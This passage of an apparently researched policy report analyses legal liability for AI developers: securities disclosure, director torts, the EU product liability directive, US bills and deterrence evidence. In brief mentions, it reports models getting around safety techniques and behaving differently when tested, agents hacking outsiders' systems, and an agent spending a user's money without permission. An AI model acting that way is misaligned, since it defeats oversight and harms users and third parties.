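Federal law requires a company to disclose the main risks of investing before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its October filing to these risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that insurers might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Gadinis highlights Anthropic's further admissions that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

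The company also has to keep the filing accurate until it sells the shares. On 2 November Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically speeds up progress (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

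Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable, and so are its directors unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that ground over a privacy flaw it had found but not disclosed.

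A director can be personally liable to someone who bought shares relying on a careless description of a danger in a company filing, yet owe nothing as a director to someone the danger injures. The filing may still help the injured person, who could use it to show that the company foresaw the harm. A majority of the board must sign it, so Anthropic's directors can hardly deny knowing that the company's monitoring has gaps.

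### Directors and officers who take part in a tort

Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but it doesn't protect anyone from liability for their own torts. A lorry driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is personally liable even if he was working at the time, and the same principle applies to a chief executive.

The leading California case is *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986). A woman who lived in a condominium had put up outdoor lights because of local crime, and the owners' association made her disconnect them. An intruder attacked her in her home that night. California's Supreme Court held that she could sue the association's directors as well as the association, because they allegedly knew of the danger and ordered her to disconnect the lights. Under the court's rule, a director is liable only if he took part in the wrong, or knew or had reason to know of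 a danger under his control and carelessly failed to act. The business judgment rule didn't protect the directors, because it doesn't apply to claims by outsiders for personal injury.

This is the most likely way to hold Sam Altman personally liable in *Raine*. The parents allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If they proved that, and that more testing would have prevented their son's death, Altman's position at OpenAI would be no defence. An outside director who attended four meetings a year and never heard about the dispute would be much harder to hold liable.

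China's company law goes further. Since July 2024, it has made directors and senior managers liable alongside the company if they harm an outsider intentionally or through gross negligence while doing their jobs.

Megan Garcia also sued Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alleging that they had helped build a dangerous product. They asked Judge Conway to drop them from the case, arguing that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. She kept them in the case in her May 2025 ruling, which did not decide whether either man had been careless. The case settled before any court decided that question.

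## Duties written into statute

Judges made most of the duties that AI developers now owe, which is one reason plaintiffs and developers are still arguing about whether a chatbot is a product. A legislature can settle such a question in advance, as the European Union has done in a product liability law that applies from 9 December 2026. The US Congress has considered several new duties for AI developers but has not enacted any.

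### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and requires EU member states to write the new ones into national law. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff one day earlier, so the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, unless its developer later modifies it so heavily that the law treats it as a new product.

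Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer, and its liability is strict. In California, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, but doing so wouldn't let it avoid liability in Europe.

Information still isn't a product, and developers will probably rely on that. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's bad advice. The user could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produced the advice itself, and the directive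 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, any recall, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. A warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it is hard for the manufacturer to avoid liability by blaming an AI agent's autonomy.

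Under California's consumer-expectations test, a flattering chatbot becomes easier to defend as the public gets used to flattery. The European test refers to the safety people are "entitled" to expect, so a court there can find that a chatbot should be safer than the ones people are used to.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

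Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can also require the developer to compile the evidence in a form that an outsider can understand. This is a big change in countries where parties to a lawsuit have traditionally had to disclose very little.

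The other is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

If the claimant establishes a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation too. In complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, has to show only that it is likely. The directive's examples of such difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

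The broader rule helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally need to be almost certain of a disputed fact before they accept it, so a claimant who has to show only a likelihood gains a lot. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant may gain little if "likely" means more likely than not.

### Losses, updates and open-source software

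Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. They can't recover for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy, though other laws may cover these. So a company such as Hugging Face probably has no claim, and neither does a person whose savings an AI agent steals.

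Victims who qualify get strong protection. A developer can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes them, and member states can't cap the amount. The developer owes no less if a third party, such as a criminal who exploited a flaw in the product, helped cause the harm, although a court can reduce the award if the victim was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

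A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous chatbot online without fixing it may have to pay compensation for the harm it causes. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

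The defence most likely to help AI developers applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was under the developer's control. The developer must prove this, and its own ignorance is not enough. A developer might use this defence for a strange new failure in an AI agent, but claimants will reply that everyone in the industry knows agents behave unexpectedly. Member states may restrict the defence, and Finland has long excluded it.

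Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app would be liable for the model's defects. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to it on its own servers. The free release helps advertise the paid service, so a court could well call it commercial. The court might also doubt that a model is open source if the licence restricts what people may do with it.

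### One injury in Budapest and San Diego

Suppose a developer releases an overly agreeable chatbot in January 2027. For two months it agrees with a teacher that her colleagues are poisoning her, and she is hospitalized with psychosis. She could live in Budapest, where the directive is already part of Hungarian law, or in San Diego.

She would first have to persuade a judge in San Diego that the chatbot is a product, or else prove that the developer was careless. If she sued in Budapest, the developer's only argument would be that her complaint is really about information.

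She would probably see more of the developer's documents in San Diego, because American discovery is broader. In Budapest she would start with her transcripts and medical records, and ask the court to order disclosure of the developer's tests. If the developer withheld them, the court would have to presume a defect. An American judge can also punish a party for withholding evidence, but has more choice about how.

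She may have less to prove about the defect itself in California. Under *Barker*, she would need to show only that the design caused her injury, and the developer would then have to justify the design. The Budapest teacher has to prove a defect unless one of the presumptions applies.

The directive could help her most in proving causation. Suppose statistics show a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot's flaw caused her illness. With no other evidence, she would lose in San Diego because the chance is below half. In Budapest she could ask the court to presume causation, arguing that this kind of flaw typically causes this kind of harm. The developer would then try to rebut the presumption with the same statistics, since they imply a 60 per cent chance that she would have become ill anyway. Her transcripts may therefore decide the case in either city.

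Her psychosis clearly counts as damage in Budapest. In San Diego, the developer might call it an emotional injury, which negligence law covers less fully, and its terms might require arbitration. But if a California jury heard her case, it could award far more, including punitive damages, which European courts rarely allow. The directive should make her case easier to win in Budapest, though she would probably receive less money.

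### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December to adopt the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps but had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

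If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the government for its delay.

National laws may also differ. States are generally not allowed to be stricter or more lenient than the directive, but the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

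### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. Unlike the product rules, it could have helped companies and people with purely financial losses, where national law already let them claim.

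In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Some critics also blame American pressure. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump.

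The intrusions by AI agents have revived the argument. In October 2026 socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Under the product directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover a model that escapes from a test abroad.

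Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The act lets regulators demand information from makers of general-purpose models and fine them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the EU's AI Office has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. Fines may deter companies, but they don't compensate victims. Kokalari's argument is a better reason to see how the AI Act works before adding to it than to think victims already have a remedy.

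### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI liability statute, so its courts start from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of care if the product reaches her as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. The Lords assumed that her account was true, and the case settled before it was proved.

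For new situations, courts look to *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), in which investors sued unsuccessfully after relying on a company's audited accounts. Under *Caparo*, a duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the parties, and a result that is fair, just and reasonable. The UK Supreme Court has since said that judges should follow existing precedents where they can rather than apply these conditions to every case. A user injured by a chatbot could argue that her case is close to *Donoghue*. A stranger who lost money to an AI agent would find it harder to establish a duty.

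In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a draft legal statement on AI harms for consultation. The group thought that an AI system can't itself be liable, because it isn't a legal person, and that ordinary negligence principles can deal with most cases. Such a statement doesn't bind judges, though they may find it persuasive. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing Britain's 1987 product liability statute, which covers "goods" and leaves the position of software uncertain. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Someone injured by a chatbot there may therefore soon have a better claim than someone injured in England.

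A Chinese court has taken the opposite approach to the EU's, treating a chatbot as a service rather than a product and holding that the company behind it was liable only if it was at fault. A man had asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan, but the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a ruling made public in January 2026. The court found that the company had taken sufficient care by warning users about errors and using accepted techniques to reduce them. It also held that the chatbot's offer didn't bind the company, because an AI system can't make legal promises of its own.

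The man had not shown any real loss, so the case was easy for the company. The court's reasoning would matter more to someone who was physically injured, because she would have to prove fault in Hangzhou but not in Budapest.

### What American legislators have proposed

The American proposals differ mainly in which harms they cover and in whether the victim can sue.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Standard | Who could sue | Status in early December 2026 |
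|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar disasters | State attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Product liability | Injured people; federal and state attorneys general | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
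| Trump America AI Act (Senator Blackburn) | Developers and deployers | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Injured people; federal and state attorneys general | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Not settled | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs | Introduced around 1 October, not passed |
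| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers of AI agents | Liability for harm their agents cause | Injured people, including third parties | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
| GUARD Act (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) | Companies that offer companion chatbots | No companion chatbots for minors; age checks | Government lawyers | Introduced in October 2025, not passed |

None of the federal proposals has become law. Bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, which should especially help Lori Trahan's bill, because her party will control the House committee she sits on. Dick Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

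SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't cause a disaster, to write a safety plan, and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. But the cost and size threshold spared start-ups and applied to the companies best able to pay for testing. A year later California passed SB 53, which contains no general duty of reasonable care.

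The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the closest American counterpart to the EU directive. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, and unreasonably dangerous defects present when they deployed the system. Pointing to a reasonable alternative design would be one way for a plaintiff to challenge a design, but not the only one. The bill would also settle whether ChatGPT is a product, a question that has taken up much of the litigation. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill that also applies product liability to AI, though a model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it.

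Marsha Blackburn's draft bill is nearly 300 pages long and combines a duty of care with many other proposals. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the bill would also repeal Section 230 after a time and require outside audits for political bias. The bill's breadth probably makes it harder to pass, because a senator who likes the duty of care may dislike the rest.

The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act respond to the AI agents that broke into other people's systems. At a hearing on 30 September, senators of both parties argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Graham (2026) reported the next day that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced their bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third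 parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If the final text covers financial loss, the Act could help the bank customers whom both the EU directive and American negligence law tend to leave out. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Senate negotiators have been working on a duty to prevent much larger disasters. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell,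 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to run them. She published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, and her position should be stronger once Democrats control the committee.

Bills to protect children have advanced further in the states than in Congress. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. At the federal level, the Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that could harm minors. It passed the Senate 91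 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Senators wrote it mainly with social media in mind, so it may not cover every chatbot.

### Objections to a statutory duty

The Trump administration's main objection to new rules is that existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). They have a point, since developers already owe a general duty of care and a new statute could simply repeat it. But relying on liability makes sense only if victims can sue, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it remains unsettled whether developers are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Even a short statute could be useful if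 it declared that AI systems are products and that people can recover the money an agent steals from them.

Manufacturers have worked under negligence law for a century, though it is as vague as a duty to prevent "foreseeable harm" or "catastrophic risks." This weakens the objection that such a duty is too vague for engineers to follow. Vagueness is a more serious problem when a regulator can use the duty to block a release, because the company then has to satisfy an official before anything has gone wrong. Published testing standards and quick access to a court would reduce the problem.

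Criminal liability needs more caution. If a company were guilty whenever its agent broke into a computer, engineers could be prosecuted for failures that nobody intended and that careful testing had missed. But prosecutors would almost never succeed if they had to prove that managers intended the intrusion. A sensible compromise would be to punish people who ran an agent knowing it was likely to attack outsiders, and to leave carelessness to the civil courts.

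The GUARD Act's age checks raise a privacy problem, because a company can't identify children without also checking adults. Many people would hesitate to show identification before telling a chatbot about their health. An outright ban would also take chatbots away from teenagers who use them harmlessly. A duty to design for young users, like the one in the Kids Online Safety Act, avoids the ban but leaves companies less certain about what they have to do.

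Federal proposals also differ in how they would affect state law, which may matter more to victims than the wording of the duty. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), Blackburn's draft would override certain state AI rules but permit stricter ones, and might leave general consumer protection law alone. The Senate negotiators' draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Developers reasonably say that they can't follow fifty different sets of safety rules. But if Congress barred state claims over those risks and let only the government enforce the federal duty, the victims of a disaster could have fewer rights than they do now.

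## Whether liability makes developers safer

People who would leave AI safety to liability law, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, assume that developers will prevent more harm if they may have to pay for it. Economists have worked out when this should be true and have tested it on doctors, drivers and manufacturers. No one has yet done a comparable study of AI developers.

### Care and activity

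A company can reduce the harm it causes by taking more care or by doing less of whatever is risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two liability rules affect these decisions.

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when it decides how much of an activity to do. Courts could examine that decision, but they rarely do. As *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out, a court will check whether a driver was speeding but not whether he drives more than his trips are worth. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident. It still buys any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it also has a reason to drop an activity that does more harm than it earns.

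Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million by releasing an AI agent. Without a safeguard, the agent would cause strangers an expected $50 million in losses. A $5 million safeguard would reduce those losses to $30 million. The developer would buy the safeguard under either rule, but whether it released the agent would depend on the rule.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the release | $20 million | $20 million |
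| Cost of the safeguard | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damages | None | $30 million |
| Developer's expected result | $15 million gain | $15 million loss |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

If the table covers everyone affected, strict liability gives the better result because it prevents a release that would cost strangers more than the developer gains. But if users would gain $40 million more from the agent than they pay for it, the release is worth $25 million overall, and strict liability would still prevent it. This example illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the benefits of AI that developers aren't paid for exceed its uncompensated harms, which nobody has measured.

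The difference between liability rules matters most for strangers, who don't buy the product. Customers who understand a danger will pay less for the product, so the company has some reason to reduce the danger under any rule.

Shavell's comparison assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run. In practice, many victims never sue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. Few people would hire a lawyer over that. If only one victim in twenty recovers, even a strictly liable developer pays for just 5 per cent of the harm, and neither rule deters developers enough.

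### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

Judges could make developers strictly liable without new legislation by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held him liable although he had not been careless himself. Under section 20 of the Restatement on physical harm, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

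Developers would dispute the first condition by citing *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A railway tank car had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. It reasoned that ordinary care can prevent such leaks, so negligence law can deal with them. A plaintiff could reply that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent reliably stay within its limits. A developer that defends itself against a negligence claim by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable would help the plaintiff prove this point.

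The second condition, that the activity be uncommon, is harder to apply. Chatbots are widely used, but only a few companies train the most capable models. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission as common because power lines run through every community, even though few companies operate them, and a developer would argue that the same reasoning covers AI. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop this condition because it exempts dangerous activities simply for being widespread, but courts have not done so.

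Ryan Calo predicts that courts won't hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction fits better with an older version of the test for strict liability, in which judges also weigh an activity's value to the community. Many states still use that version. But Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

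*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) raises a different difficulty, which is that strict liability presumes the defendant can control the danger it created. A developer may not be able to control everything an autonomous agent does, but it decides whether to release the agent, and that is the decision strict liability is best at influencing.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can cover the decision to release a dangerous system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities. He also makes a more unusual proposal for disasters too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. The threat of damages after such a disaster does little to deter developers, because there may be no solvent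 company left to sue or no court to hear the case. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have gone much worse.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $2 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million. The same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, for which a court could order $50 million in compensation. To make the developer face the whole expected loss in advance, punitive damages in the smaller case would have to be

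$200 million ÷ 0.1 = $2 billion

A developer that expected such an award would have a reason to fix the flaw or delay the release, even if it did not fear being sued after the larger disaster.

The proposal addresses a real gap in deterrence, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $200 million. Current law is also an obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is 40 times the compensation. Weil's method also fails if the catastrophe is the first serious accident.

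### A model bill for catastrophic harm

A legislature could instead impose strict liability by statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offered a model bill, which covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

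- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Victims and attorneys general could sue under the bill. It would exempt users, universities and companies that build on the model, and it would void contracts that make those companies reimburse the developer. The Illinois bill that OpenAI reportedly supported uses almost the same thresholds of deaths and property damage, but it would protect developers from liability for harms above them.

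The Future of Life Institute argues that developing the most powerful AI is like blasting or storing explosives, because a high risk remains even with safeguards. It also argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" when a few laboratories hold the evidence. That overstates the difficulty, since plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through discovery. But discovery is slow and expensive, and a victim of a cyberattack may struggle to reach that stage.

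Some of the bill's triggers are vague. Nobody can say in advance how much disruption to a power grid is "significant", and a developer may not learn that its model can cause a catastrophe until the model has caused one. The 12-month period is also awkward. If scattered accidents killed 99 people in a year, their families would have to prove fault or a defect, but one more death could make the developer strictly liable for all 100. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to specified dangerous conduct, such as unauthorised hacking by an agent, regardless of the number of victims.

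Open-weight developers have a stronger objection. Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that someone causes with the model or a modified version. Since the developer has no control over the model after release, it can reduce its exposure only by making the model less capable or keeping the weights private. Supporters can answer that a company should think hard before releasing something it can't take back. But the rule would be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer with no American assets, so Americans might get their open-weight models from abroad instead.

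### Evidence from roads, hospitals and aircraft

The theory predicts that people take less care when their liability falls. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia tested this in a 2004 study of American traffic deaths from 1970 to 1998. Some states had adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less scope to sue the other driver. They estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent.

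Results for medicine are mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, five states capped what patients could win for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, compared hospitals there with hospitals in states without new caps and found that preventable complications gradually became more common after the caps. But Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found little benefit from liability in a 2019 study of American military hospitals, where patients on active duty can't sue over their treatment but relatives treated there can. They found that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, and they could not detect any harm to patients. This suggests that some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits doesn't make patients safer.

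Less liability may have made small aircraft safer. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared planes before and after they reached that age and estimated that the exemption reduced the probability of an accident by roughly 14 per cent. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The study covers planes already in use, so it doesn't measure how liability affects the design of new ones.

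An AI developer has much more control over its product than the maker of a 20-year-old plane does. Users of a hosted chatbot can't inspect or repair it, and the victims of a rogue agent usually can't protect themselves. The aircraft result is therefore most relevant to businesses that deploy agents, because they might supervise the agents less if the developer always paid for the harm.

The medical results apply only partly to AI developers for another reason. Most doctors have malpractice insurance whose price depends little on their own record, so a lawsuit mainly takes up their time and hurts their reputation. A large AI company may have to pay much of a judgment itself, which should make liability a stronger deterrent. But hospitals treat similar patients every day and can learn which mistakes lead to claims, while AI developers have few comparable cases from which to learn how to prevent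 a rare disaster.

### Evidence on innovation

The best evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from medical implants. Around 1990, thousands of patients had trouble with jaw implants that contained Teflon, a material made by DuPont. The implants' manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

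In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after implant makers' suppliers became afraid of lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others, although the implant makers' own legal position had hardly changed. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998.

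A model developer is also a supplier, and it might likewise refuse customers in health care or education if it were liable for everything they built. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so it lost little by leaving, whereas selling access to models is a large part of an AI developer's business. A developer is therefore more likely to raise prices, restrict certain uses or demand safeguards than to abandon its customers. A fall in patents also isn't necessarily a loss to society, since some of the products that were never developed might have been dangerous.

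Liability can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell after states limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more product research, but those with very high costs did less. Similarly, moderate liability might lead AI developers to do more research on monitoring and age checks, while extreme liability might keep useful models off the market. None of these studies shows how high liability would have to be before it discouraged innovation in AI.

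### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Several chatbot companies added safeguards soon after families sued them. Character Technologies announced new safety features the week Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. A year later it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing the ban as "more conservative than our peers". OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five weeks after the parents of Adam Raine sued.

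The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but the companies were under other pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. California passed its companion chatbot law the following month, and senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before Character Technologies announced its own ban. Parents and journalists were criticising the companies throughout. The companies may also have been preparing some of the changes before anyone sued.

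Companies have made similar changes without a lawsuit. After Alexa suggested a dangerous electrical stunt to a child in 2021, Amazon quickly updated it to block such answers, according to Haykel. In April 2025 a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a company policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor apologised, gave refunds and promised to label replies written by AI. Fear of bad publicity or lost customers can explain these responses.

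A better test would compare companies that families had sued with similar companies that had not been sued, and measure injuries as well as new features. That would be difficult with so few companies, especially since the others learn from a lawsuit against one of them. If OpenAI's rivals added parental controls because the Raines sued OpenAI, the comparison would show no effect even though the lawsuit had worked.

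Voluntary changes can also be temporary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told a court that the Character.AI ban applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, and that a buyer could undo it at any time. A court order or a binding settlement would be harder to reverse.

### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a very large judgment deters a small company less than it would deter one that could pay in full. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $500,000 (1 per cent of its assets). If a safeguard that cost $3 million a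 year would remove the danger, a company that could pay for the accident would buy it, but the start-up would save money by going without it.

This weakens both liability rules, and it may also affect how companies organise themselves. A large company could put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts only occasionally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, even the richest developers would be judgment-proof if they couldn't raise the money.

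### Character.AI's bankruptcy

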